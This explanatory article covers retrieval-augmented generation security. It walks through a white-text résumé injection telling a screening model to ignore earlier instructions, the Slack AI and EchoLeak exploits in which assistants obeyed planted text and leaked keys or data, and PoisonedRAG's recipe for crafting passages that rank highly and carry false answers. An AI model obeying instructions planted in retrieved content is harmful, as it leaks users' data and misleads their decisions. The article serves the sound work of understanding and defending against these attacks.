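# Retrieval-augmented generation as an attack surface: knowledge-base poisoning and hidden text in screened documents

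## How a retrieval pipeline reads documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages fetched from a document store when the question is asked. The store, also called a knowledge base or corpus, may hold a company's manuals, court rulings, or job applicants' résumés. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A language model stores what it learns in training in its parameters, and that knowledge is hard to expand or revise. With RAG, an operator can change the information available to the system by changing the documents.

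Anyone who can get a document into the store can influence the system's answers. Adding or changing documents for this purpose is called knowledge-base poisoning, and a passage an attacker puts in the store is a planted passage. Some attackers also use hidden text, which software extracts from a document but a person looking at the rendered page cannot see. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that neither method requires access to the model or to the user's question. Their survey covers 135 works on RAG security. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 42 describe attacks that act on the stored material before retrieval.

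### One résumé, from upload to answer

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) illustrates the pipeline's stages with a hiring example in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. An applicant adds white text on a white background to a résumé, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and recommend the applicant. The résumé enters a screening system that uses RAG. When someone later asks the system about the candidate's qualifications, the model follows the hidden text, and an unqualified candidate advances.

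OWASP wrote this as an illustrative scenario and names no employer or product. The trade outlet SC Media presents what looks like the same story as "one documented example". It then describes two corporate clients sharing a database, which closely resembles OWASP's second scenario. SC Media's account is therefore poor evidence that the attack has happened.

**Submission.** The applicant uploads a file, typically a PDF. OWASP advises operators, as a general precaution, to accept data only from trusted and verified sources. An employer that takes applications from the public cannot do that, because strangers write them.

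**Text extraction.** Software pulls the characters out of the file. A PDF stores characters together with drawing information such as position, size and colour. A simple extractor keeps only the characters, so the white sentence comes out looking like any other. Colour is only one of several ways to hide text. OWASP proposes using an extraction tool that ignores formatting and also detects hidden content. These requirements conflict, because discarding the colour also discards the evidence that the sentence was invisible.

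The system splits the extracted text into short passages called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into about 21 million separate chunks of 100 words each. A 500-word résumé cut the same way would yield five. Where the cuts fall determines whether the hidden sentence shares a chunk with the applicant's job history or with less relevant material.

**Embedding.** A second model, the encoder, turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Lewis and colleagues used one encoder for documents and another for questions, both built on BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The encoder receives only characters, so hidden words affect the embedding just as visible words do.

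**Storage.** The system saves each embedding with its chunk in an index that it can search quickly. The applicant has nothing more to do, although the recruiter may not ask a question for weeks. The security company Invicti writes in its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that an injection in a RAG corpus persists after a session ends and can affect every later session that draws on the store.

**Retrieval.** The recruiter's question goes through an encoder too, and the system compares the resulting vector **q** with the vector **d** of each stored chunk. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two:

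$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The value runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match. The system then passes on the k passages most similar to the question, called the top-k.

Suppose the recruiter asks whether the applicant has supervised warehouse staff. This example uses vectors of three invented numbers to show the arithmetic, though real embeddings have hundreds. Let the question's vector be (2, 1, 2), which has magnitude 3.

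| Passage from the résumé | Vector | Length | Inner product with the question | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: job as shift supervisor | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 8 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| B: forklift licence and safety courses | (2, −1, 2) | 3 | 7 | 7 / (3 × 3) = 0.78 |
| C: languages and volunteer work | (−3, 6, 6) | 9 | 12 | 12 / (3 × 9) = 0.44 |

With k = 2, the model receives A and B. The hidden sentence reaches the model if it is in A but not if it is in C, though a question about languages might retrieve C. OWASP's scenario assumes that the search returns the chunk with the hidden text. That is reasonable for a short résumé or a search restricted to one candidate's file, but much less safe in a store of thousands of files. Attackers who poison large knowledge bases write their passages to rank highly in the search.

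Lewis and colleagues ranked passages by the inner product, without dividing by the vectors' lengths. On the invented numbers above, that rule would put C first and drop B. The two rules give the same order when all the stored vectors have equal length, which many systems ensure by rescaling them.

**Prompt assembly.** The system joins the retrieved passages to the question and hands the result to the model. In the original design this happened one passage at a time. For a question x and a possible answer y, one version computed

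$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

where p(z | x) is the weight that the retriever gives to passage z, and p(y | x, z) is the probability of the answer given that passage. A passage with a weight of 0.1 could add at most 0.1 to the probability of any answer. A system built on a present-day chat model usually places the operator's instructions, all k passages and the question in a single prompt. That arrangement has no such ceiling, and a passage that only just made the top-k can still change the whole answer.

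In the answer stage, the model writes its reply from everything in the prompt and from its own training. Training can supply the answer even when retrieval fails. On a standard set of search questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Training doesn't supply facts about a private applicant, so the model depends on the file for them.

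### Instructions that arrive as data

The hidden sentence in the résumé is an indirect prompt injection, which steers a model through material it reads, unlike a direct injection, which the user types. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker with no access to a system could affect other people's sessions by placing prompts in data the system was likely to retrieve. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running untrusted program code.

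One of their tests used Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, which could read the web page open in a user's browser. Instructions on the page influenced the model even when the user could not see them. The researchers also warned that a model retrieving from personal files or documentation would be open to the same attack if someone tampered with those files. Their qualitative demonstrations on the systems of early 2023 established that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it worked.

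The pipeline is vulnerable because the operator's rules, the retrieved passages and the question all reach the model as one sequence of text. According to OWASP's *LLM01*, from a pre-2025 edition of its list, language models do not separate instructions from external data, so no fool-proof prevention exists within the model. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* gives a similar explanation but leaves more room for a remedy, stating that a model cannot reliably tell the two apart unless the application's design enforces the difference.

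An instruction injection tells the model what to do, such as to rate a candidate highly. A data injection adds false or padded content, such as a hidden list of skills, to influence the model's output without giving it an instruction. Applicants can use either kind. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes résumé injection as hiding keywords or commands in a PDF.

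Researchers measure such attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{attempts that produce the intended result}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

Each study has its own definition of a successful attack. In a question-answering test, success may mean producing one particular wrong answer. In hiring, it could mean a higher score, a place on the shortlist or a recommendation. A padded résumé that gains two points out of a hundred has a higher score but may still miss the shortlist and the recommendation. Measuring success also requires testing the same résumé without the injection, because some candidates would have received the recommendation anyway.

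An attack's measured success rate also depends on whether the experiment includes the retrieval step. Suppose the search returns a planted passage in 60% of attempts, and the model follows it in half of those. The success rate for the full pipeline is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. An experimenter who pastes the same passage straight into the prompt would report 50%, which is correct for the model alone but not for an attack on the retrieval system.

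### Three ways to screen a résumé

"The AI" that reads résumés can be any of three kinds of software, and hidden text affects each differently.

A **keyword filter** checks the extracted text for terms such as "Python" or "registered nurse" and passes or ranks the file by the matches. A hidden list of skills can fool it, so it is open to data injection. A hidden order to recommend the candidate does not work, because the filter uses no language model and can only match the order's words like any other text.

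In **direct reading**, the system gives a language model the whole résumé, perhaps with the job description, and asks for a summary or a score. In an example from OWASP's older entry, a recruiter asks a model to summarise a résumé and say whether the person is a good candidate, and an injection in the résumé makes the model say yes. Both instruction injection and data injection can work. The attack is easier than in RAG because the text doesn't have to outrank other passages and reaches the model whenever the extractor picks it up. If the system handles each applicant separately, the damage usually stays within one evaluation.

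**Retrieval from a store of résumés** is RAG in the strict sense. A recruiter can ask about one person or about the whole pool, such as which applicants have run a night shift. This design is also open to both kinds of injection, but only if the search returns the chunk that contains the injected text. When it does, the injection can affect more than the attacker's own application, because a chunk from one applicant's file can enter the prompt beside chunks from rivals' files and change what the model writes about them. This can happen again each time a question retrieves the chunk. An applicant may also try to influence the ranking by wording a passage to closely match the questions recruiters are likely to ask.

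An injection that works when a model reads a whole document may fail in a RAG system. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* describes an applicant who splits a malicious prompt into parts of a résumé that take effect in combination. A model that reads the whole résumé receives all the parts together. A RAG system may place them in different chunks, and the attack then works only if a single question retrieves all of them.

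Vendors sell mixtures of these designs. Promptfoo's *Resume Embedded Instruction Hijack*, an entry in a testing company's vulnerability database, lists applicant-tracking systems that use models to parse, rank or score résumés separately from hiring pipelines that run RAG over candidate documents. An employer may well put a keyword filter in front of either. A test result from one design is therefore weak evidence about another until someone has checked which stages the text must pass.

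### Where OWASP files the case

OWASP placed the white-text résumé under vector and embedding weaknesses and labeled it "Data Poisoning", but the mechanism is prompt injection. The hidden instruction can still work when the model receives the file directly, without embeddings or an index. The older OWASP entry describes that case under prompt injection. OWASP had no other obvious place for it then, because the category for vectors and embeddings arrived only with the 2025 edition, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* records. The categories overlap even in the 2025 edition, where the prompt injection entry includes both the résumé with the split prompt and a case in which an attacker alters a document in a RAG repository.

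*OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from the security-training company HackerDNA, says that attacks on the vector layer exploit the geometry of the embedding space, so many succeed even when the retrieved text contains nothing malicious. This describes an applicant who tunes a passage to rank first for likely questions, but not one who hides an instruction to the model.

OWASP's choice can still be defended. Xu and colleagues classify an attack by the first point at which it acts on the pipeline, so they count commands in planted documents as knowledge poisoning, because the attacker must first get the document into the corpus. By that rule the résumé is also poisoning, whatever its text does later. The label affects which defenses a reader will find. The vector entry covers access rights, data validation and retrieval logs, while the older prompt injection entry recommends other measures,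 including limits on what the model may do and human approval of its actions. The white-text résumé calls for both sets of measures, so a reader who consults only the vector entry will miss some of them.

The current OWASP top 10 for LLM applications is the 2026 edition. Its publication page is dated August 3 (OWASP, 2026), and OWASP confirmed it as the latest edition in a September 2 announcement (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection remains first, and vector and embedding weaknesses now rank ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, which was produced in partnership with the OWASP project. Invicti describes the scope of the vector category as unchanged.

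The ranks are weak evidence of how often attacks occur. According to Invicti, a community vote made up three-quarters of the weighting, and a set of 7,714 recorded incidents made up the rest. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if only the incidents had counted. The low incident count may be due to good defences that stop attacks before they become incidents, as OWASP says, but it could also mean that attacks are rare or that victims don't notice them. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases, and a recruiter misled by white text on a white page would have no reason to report anything.

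## Why answers inherit the integrity of the knowledge base

Incident counts cannot show how often people plant text in document stores, but the design of a RAG system is enough to show why planted text can work. The argument has three premises:

1. The model bases its answer on the retrieved text.
2. The retriever selects text by its similarity to the question, not by its truth or its author's authority.
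3. Someone the operator does not control can write to the store.

Someone who can add or alter content in the knowledge base can influence the system's answers. A knowledge base has integrity when nobody has added or altered its content without authorization. If it loses integrity, the system's answers can too.

The outsider can influence answers but not necessarily choose them, and how much influence they have depends on how far each premise holds in a particular system. Each premise has an obvious objection. A model may stick to what it learned in training, legitimate passages may outweigh the planted one, and many knowledge bases are closed to outsiders.

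### When a passage contradicts the model's training

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) gives a notation for the first objection. The prior, P<sub>θ</sub>(a | q), is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to answer a when it sees only the question q. When the model also sees retrieved text c, the probability becomes P<sub>θ</sub>(a | q, c). According to the objection, if the retrieved text supports a different answer from the prior, the model will still give the answer the prior favours.

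An early experiment supported that prediction. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) recounts that in 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages to contradict what models had learned, and the models tended to answer from memory. Later researchers traced the result to the crude swaps, which made the passages implausible. Models readily adopted contradicting text when it was coherent. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models followed fluent passages over their own training 96% of the time.

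*ClashEval* (2024) tested six leading models, including GPT-4o, and found that they overrode their own correct knowledge with incorrect retrieved content more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the retrieved claim was far from the truth, and more often when they had been unsure of their first answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise reports that models rely on memory for well-known facts and defer to the context when their confidence is low.

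The newer results in *Three Regimes* cast doubt on how much a model's confidence in its trained knowledge protects it. With a single passage in the prompt, four of the five models tested followed the passage in about 97% to 100% of cases where their trained knowledge was uncertain, and in 94% to 99% where it was certain. The set-up may explain part of the disagreement, because the prompts didn't tell the models to recall what they had learned, though ordinary RAG prompts don't usually do that either.

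*DenialRAG* (2026) tentatively suggests that stronger or more recent models check retrieved claims against their training more often, so a passage that merely asserts a wrong answer may fail on them. The paper therefore proposes an attack in which the planted passage names the correct answer and explains why readers should reject it in favour of the attacker's. This gives the model a reason to disregard what it learned in training.

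All these experiments concern facts that a model could have learned in training. A model has little or no prior knowledge of a company's refund policy or a private applicant's work history to weigh against a false document. Confidence about facts also doesn't prevent an instruction injection, which need not contradict any fact. The objection therefore applies somewhat to a system that answers general-knowledge questions, but very little to one that screens résumés.

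### Similarity, authority and the honest majority

The similarity score that ranks passages depends only on their wording, which the writer chooses. It does not account for who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

The second premise describes the standard design, which an operator can change. Some systems search only approved folders, and some rerank the results by a trust score before passing them to the model. The premise only partly applies to systems with such controls.

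A source's authority can also matter again at the answer stage, when a passage names its source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional entities such as people, buildings and companies, and attributed the tables to different kinds of source. Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, with private persons and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual.

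Schuster and colleagues invented every agency and newspaper they used, so none had a record of being right, and the labels alone changed the models' answers. An attacker who writes a passage can presumably write a label into it as well. The models' preference for institutional sources therefore helps only if the operator's own software attaches the source names, from records that the attacker cannot edit.

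A majority of honest passages in the knowledge base does not reliably protect the answer, because an attacker who can add one document can often add several. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier findings that models tend to follow the majority, which helps when four retrieved passages are honest and one is planted. But if the system retrieves five passages, and five planted ones match the question better than the four honest ones, the model receives only planted passages. Planted passages may still sway the model when honest ones are also retrieved, since Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. They reduced this repetition effect by up to 79.2% with additional training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

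The order of the passages also affects the answer. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,781 items in which parts of the supplied text contradicted each other. The models resolved these conflicts poorly and consistently favoured the evidence that came earlier. In a system that places the best match first, a passage written to rank highly would also benefit from this bias.

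In a further test, Schuster and colleagues gave models the cautious option of declining to answer when their passages disagreed. Most models assigned that option a probability below 50%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave it 59.4%, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave it 1.5%.

Honest passages may offer little protection against poisoning even when they are the large majority. In an experiment that Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) ran for *TRIS*, a proposed defence, the undefended system passed 50 passages to the model, of which the attackers had written at most five. The attack still succeeded for 64% to 87% of questions, depending on the question set. The other 45 or more passages did not all support the correct answer, since a passage can rank in the top 50 without addressing the question. The model, GPT-3.5-turbo, is also old by now. Still, honest passages can counter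 poisoned ones only if they answer the same question, and for many questions a knowledge base has one such passage or none. For example, an applicant's forklift licence is likely to be mentioned only in her own file.

### Who can write to the store

The third objection often confuses permission to query the knowledge base with permission to add to it. An operator who describes an assistant as internal usually means that only staff can question it, but the premise concerns who can add text. OWASP's entry on vector weaknesses lists insiders, prompts, data seeding and unverified data providers as origins of poisoned data, and all of these can remain open when a knowledge base is closed to the public.

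A **public wiki** is the most open case, since almost anyone can edit most of its pages. Volunteers may reverse a bad edit within minutes, but a RAG operator commonly works from a copy of the site. If the operator copies the site while the bad edit is live, the edit stays in the knowledge base until the next copy. The attacker therefore has to make the edit shortly before the site is copied, or make one that nobody notices.

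Employees, and perhaps contractors and guests, can write to a **company's shared drive**, and outsiders can reach it through them. An August 2024 report by the security company PromptArmor, *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, describes an authorised employee who, in good faith, downloads a PDF containing white text and uploads it to the workplace chat service Slack, whose assistant can then retrieve it. PromptArmor thought the attack highly likely to work but had finished its tests before Slack's assistant began to read files.

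Anyone who knows a mailbox's address can send email to it. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, answers from a user's mail and the organisation's files, internal sites and chats. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but it also searches email from strangers. A planted email mainly endangers its recipients. A support ticket queue may serve a whole team, so one customer's ticket could affect the answers every member gets.

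Outsiders write nearly everything in an applicant database, and each of them has a stake in the answers. The employer usually knows who sent each file, but that doesn't help much because the sender is the person with a motive to mislead.

The closed-store objection holds for some systems. If a store contains only manuals approved by a few editors, an outsider has no direct way to add documents, and the remaining threats are dishonest editors, stolen accounts and review errors. Few organisations would limit an assistant to such a store, because much of an assistant's usefulness comes from searching mail, chat and shared files.

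### Integrity, accuracy and confidentiality

Integrity does not guarantee accuracy. A manual that nobody has tampered with may give last year's prices, and a RAG system will repeat them. Someone without permission can also edit the manual and get the new prices right, so checking a document's facts won't reveal who changed it.

Integrity is defined in terms of authority, which has limits. An applicant may add a résumé to the applicant database but may not decide how the screening model rates it. A hidden instruction to the model therefore violates integrity even if the résumé was submitted through the proper channel. Visible false claims are an ordinary accuracy problem instead, because applicants are authorized to describe themselves. A concealed list of skills falls between these cases, because the applicant is describing herself but has also arranged, uninvited, for the software to read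 something the recruiter cannot see.

Confidentiality concerns who can read the data. In OWASP's scenario of a shared database, a question from one group retrieves another group's documents. This breaches confidentiality but not integrity, because nobody has altered anything. Xu and colleagues also treat integrity and confidentiality as separate goals of an attack, and add availability, which an attacker violates by making the system refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions. One planted passage can serve more than one of these goals. In both deployed cases described below, the attacker's ability to write into an assistant's sources led to the exposure of private data.

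### Poisoning the store and poisoning the training data

"Data poisoning" can also mean corrupting the data from which a developer trains a model. The two attacks differ in timing, access and remedy.

| | Knowledge base | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | After the system indexes the document, each time a question retrieves it | After a training run that includes the document, wherever people use that model |
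| Access the attacker needs | Permission or a trick to write to the store | A way into the data that a developer will later train on |
| How the operator undoes it | Delete the document and its indexed chunks | Retrain or replace the model, since deleting the document leaves the trained parameters unchanged |

Munir and colleagues describe retrieval-stage poisoning as the newer threat and stress that it requires only access to the corpus. RAG attracts operators because its corpus is easy to update, which also helps attackers but makes the damage easier to repair.

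Repair is quick only after someone has found the passage, though, and a false answer doesn't always cite the document that caused it. Deleting the passage also doesn't undo what people have already done based on false answers. If an employee saved one of those answers as a report on the shared drive, the false claim stays in the knowledge base even after the original passage is gone. A bad edit to a public wiki can also poison one company's knowledge base this week and another company's training data next year.

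### Slack AI and EchoLeak

Security researchers have demonstrated the argument's three premises together in widely used products. The first is Slack AI, which answers questions from the messages in a company's Slack workspace. PromptArmor reported the attack to Slack on August 14, 2024. In its demonstration, a user had stored an API key, a code that gives access to another service, in a private channel. An attacker with an account in the same workspace created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, the search retrieved both messages, and the model followed the attacker's instruction. It showed the user a link to log in again, which would send the key to the attacker's server if clicked.

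The answer cited only the user's private channel, so it did not direct the user to the attacker's message. In a second demonstration, which produced a phishing link, the citation did lead to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were unreliable.

According to PromptArmor, Slack replied on August 19 that the evidence was insufficient and that it intended all workspace members to be able to search public channels. This reply addressed confidentiality, since nobody had read a public message without permission. PromptArmor's complaint was about integrity. Any member could post text in a public channel that entered a colleague's answer and redirected it, even if the colleague did not belong to that channel.

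PromptArmor published its findings the next day. Slack (2024) deployed a patch the same day and said the problem arose "under very limited and specific circumstances" and required an existing account in the workspace. Slack had no evidence at the time of unauthorised access to customer data, and it did not explain in its short notice what the patch changed.

The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot required neither an account nor a click. It began with an ordinary email from outside the organisation, according to Ravia, whose team at the security company Aim discovered it. The team worded the email's instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's prompt-injection filter. They also made the email long and repeated the instructions under headings on different workplace topics, expecting the system to split it into chunks that would each resemble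 a different set of questions. They did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked internally, but in their tests it fetched the email for questions on various topics.

Once Copilot had retrieved the email, it followed the instructions by taking sensitive information from the other material in its prompt and putting it in the address of an image in its answer. The user's browser automatically tried to load the image, and a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact relayed the request, with the data, to the attacker's server. Ravia's team could also make Copilot leave the email out of its references.

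According to *EchoLeak*, a case study by academics outside Microsoft (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the company received a private report of the vulnerability in January 2025 and finished fixing it on its servers in May, and the vulnerability was disclosed publicly on June 11. Customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of attackers weaponising a prompt injection to steal data from a production system, but they describe a proof of concept that Microsoft patched before publication.

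No source reports a victim. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft saying that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed exploitation as "none", according to GCVE's public record, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). These assurances are somewhat credible, since Microsoft presumably had server records to search. Customers would have struggled to check for themselves, because the attack needed no action from them and could hide its source.

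The official severity scores also show why such cases are easy to misclassify. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low one on integrity. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 and recorded no integrity impact. The attack worked because Copilot treated a stranger's text as part of the organisation's own material, but those ratings describe the damage it could do, which was mostly leaked data.

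Assistants can leak data even when nobody has tampered with the document store. In June 2026 Microsoft disclosed another critical flaw in Copilot, which it had already fixed and did not believe anyone had exploited (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026). The Next Web reports that the attack, called SearchLeak, started when a user clicked a crafted link and could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files. An attacker would not need to plant anything in the knowledge base, so tighter control over who could write to it would not have stopped the attack.

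## Knowledge-base poisoning and the two tests a planted passage must pass

The email in the EchoLeak attack worked in two steps. Its many headings got the search to return it, and its instructions then changed what Copilot wrote. An attacker who wants a false answer instead of private data must complete the same two steps, and researchers have measured each one on knowledge bases with millions of passages.

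### From random characters to false claims

Early attacks targeted only retrieval. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), Zhong and colleagues altered individual tokens (words or word fragments) in a passage to bring it closer to a set of training questions, as described in *RevPRAG* (2024). The resulting passages looked like random characters, but a retriever would return them for many different questions. The attacker needed the retriever's parameters to compute the changes. The passages also made no claim, so a model that received one had no false answer to repeat.

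Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out to control the answer as well. Their attacker picks a target question and a false target answer in advance, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The attacker can add passages to the knowledge base but cannot read what is already there, and cannot inspect or even query the model that writes the answers. With M target questions Q<sub>i</sub> and target answers R<sub>i</sub>, the attacker looks for the set of planted passages Γ that achieves

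$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i,\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma))=R_i\,\big]$$

Here D is the original knowledge base, and E is the set of top-k passages that the search returns after the planted passages are added. The bracketed term is 1 when the model gives the target answer and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the attack success rate over the target questions.

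An attacker who sees neither the store nor the model cannot solve this directly. Zou and colleagues therefore derive two conditions for each passage:

- **Retrieval condition:** the passage must be among the top-k for the target question.
- **Generation condition:** the model must give the target answer when this passage is its only context.

The generation condition only approximates the attacker's real aim, because the prompt will usually contain other passages too. The reasoning is that a passage that can produce the attacker's answer on its own also makes that answer more likely alongside other passages.

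### A passage in two parts

The two tests can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question matches it almost perfectly but gives no answer. Zou and colleagues avoid the conflict by writing each passage in two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ joins the texts end to end. Part S gets the passage into the search results, and part I carries the false claim.

To write I, the attacker asks a language model for a short text that supports the target answer. The experiments used GPT-4 and asked for 30 words. The attacker then gives the text and the question to a model. If the model doesn't produce the target answer, the attacker asks for another text, up to 50 tries. GPT-4 needed an average of 1.2 to 2.7 requests per passage, depending on the question set. For the OpenAI question, it wrote a news-like item about Tim Cook leaving Apple in a surprise change of leadership.

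The way to write S depends on what the attacker knows about the retriever. In the black-box version the attacker knows nothing about it and simply uses the target question as S, because nothing resembles a question more than the question itself. In the white-box version the attacker has the retriever's parameters and solves

$$S=\operatorname*{argmax}_{S'}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\ f_T(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

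where f<sub>Q</sub> and f<sub>T</sub> are the encoders for questions and passages. A program called HotFlip starts from the question and swaps tokens to increase the similarity, which took about 26 seconds per passage. The swaps leave a garbled opening in front of a fluent claim. White-box access is a realistic assumption for many systems, since operators often use retrievers that anyone can download. Zou and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's ChatRTX.

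### Five passages among millions

The main experiment used three public question sets, each with its own knowledge base: Natural Questions (NQ), with 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia; HotpotQA, with 5,233,329 passages from Wikipedia; and MS-MARCO, with 8,841,823 passages from web documents. For each set, Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They planted five passages for each question, the same number the system retrieved to answer it. Before the attack, the system correctly answered 70% of the questions from NQ, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS-MARCO.

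The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with the black-box version first and the white-box version second.

| Model | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97 / 97 | 99 / 94 | 91 / 90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92 / 99 | 98 / 99 | 89 / 93 |
| GPT-4 | 97 / 99 | 93 / 99 | 92 / 91 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 97 / 96 | 98 / 98 | 96 / 92 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 95 / 95 | 98 / 97 | 91 / 74 |
| Vicuna 7B | 88 / 96 | 94 / 91 | 89 / 91 |
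| Vicuna 13B | 95 / 96 | 97 / 96 | 92 / 93 |
| Vicuna 33B | 91 / 94 | 96 / 95 | 89 / 90 |

Knowing the retriever helped the attacker little. The white-box version did better than the black-box version in 11 of the 24 combinations, worse in 10 and equally well in three, even though the search returned slightly more of its passages. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip's swaps sometimes distort a passage's meaning, and that an intact question at the start helps the model connect the claim to what the user asked. An operator therefore gains little by keeping the choice of retriever secret.

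The size of the knowledge base made little difference either. With 21 million Wikipedia passages in it, the black-box version succeeded for 94% to 100% of the questions. When the researchers asked 1,000 other NQ questions, the search returned a black-box passage for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. So an operator who spot-checks a poisoned system with ordinary questions would probably notice nothing.

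Zou and colleagues tested whether a passage needs both parts by comparing the two-part passage with several alternatives, all on PaLM 2. Each cell gives the attack success rate in per cent, followed in brackets by the share of planted passages that the search returned.

| Content of the planted passage | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3 (100) | 6 (100) | 2 (100) |
| Random-looking text, after Zhong and colleagues | 1 (99) | 1 (100) | 3 (97) |
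| False claim only | 69 (48) | 100 (99) | 57 (36) |
| An order to give the target answer | 62 (73) | 93 (99) | 71 (75) |
| Question and false claim | 97 (96) | 99 (100) | 91 (89) |

Passages without a claim almost never changed the model's answer, even though the search almost always returned them. A false claim by itself was effective whenever the search returned it. On HotpotQA, the search found the claim without any added text, presumably because it already shared enough wording with the question. The fourth row shows an instruction injection that includes the target question. It was less effective than the data injection, which attaches the question to a false claim, partly because the search returned the instruction injection less often. Removing commands from documents would therefore not affect the more effective of these two attacks.

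### Retrieval times adoption

The success rate of a single planted passage is the chance of retrieval times the chance of adoption, as in the earlier example of 0.6 × 0.5. Zou and colleagues measured adoption separately by fixing how many of the five passages in the prompt were planted. With one planted passage among four honest ones, the black-box version changed the answer for 44% of the MS-MARCO questions. A value for retrieval comes from Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, who re-ran PoisonedRAG with one passage per question. On MS-MARCO their search returned a planted passage for 88% of the questions. The product is

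$$0.88\times 0.44\approx 0.39$$

so the attack should succeed for about 39% of the questions. In the re-run it succeeded for 34% to 43%, depending on the model. The two studies used different models and retrievers, so a match this close is partly luck, but the calculation also shows what limits the attack. Perfect retrieval would raise the predicted rate only from 39% to 44%, while perfect adoption would raise it to 88%.

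With several planted passages, the rate is a sum over the number j that the search returns, where a<sub>j</sub> is the chance of adoption with j planted passages in the prompt:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(j\text{ planted passages in the top-}k)\times a_j$$

Across the three question sets, adoption rose from 44–54% when one of the five retrieved passages was planted to 64–76% with two, 78–84% with three, 88–93% with four and 99–100% with all five. Suppose that, out of 100 NQ questions, the search returns all five planted passages for 88, four for eight, three for two, two for one and none for the last. In this hypothetical split, the search returns 96% of the planted passages on average, the same share Zou and colleagues observed. Applying the NQ adoption rates gives an expected overall rate of 0.88 × 1.00 + 0.08 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.84 + 0.01 × 0.76 ≈ 0.98, compared with a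 measured 97%.

Most of PoisonedRAG's success came from filling the prompt with planted passages. When the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted, the attack's success rate fell. On HotpotQA, it fell to 41% when five of the 50 retrieved passages were planted.

### One passage per question

Five passages that repeat the same false answer are also conspicuous. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) detects poisoning by looking for influential words that recur across the retrieved passages. Other researchers have studied how much an attacker can do with one passage, which has to compete with legitimate ones in the prompt. Their attacks focus on increasing adoption, as the arithmetic above suggests an attacker should.

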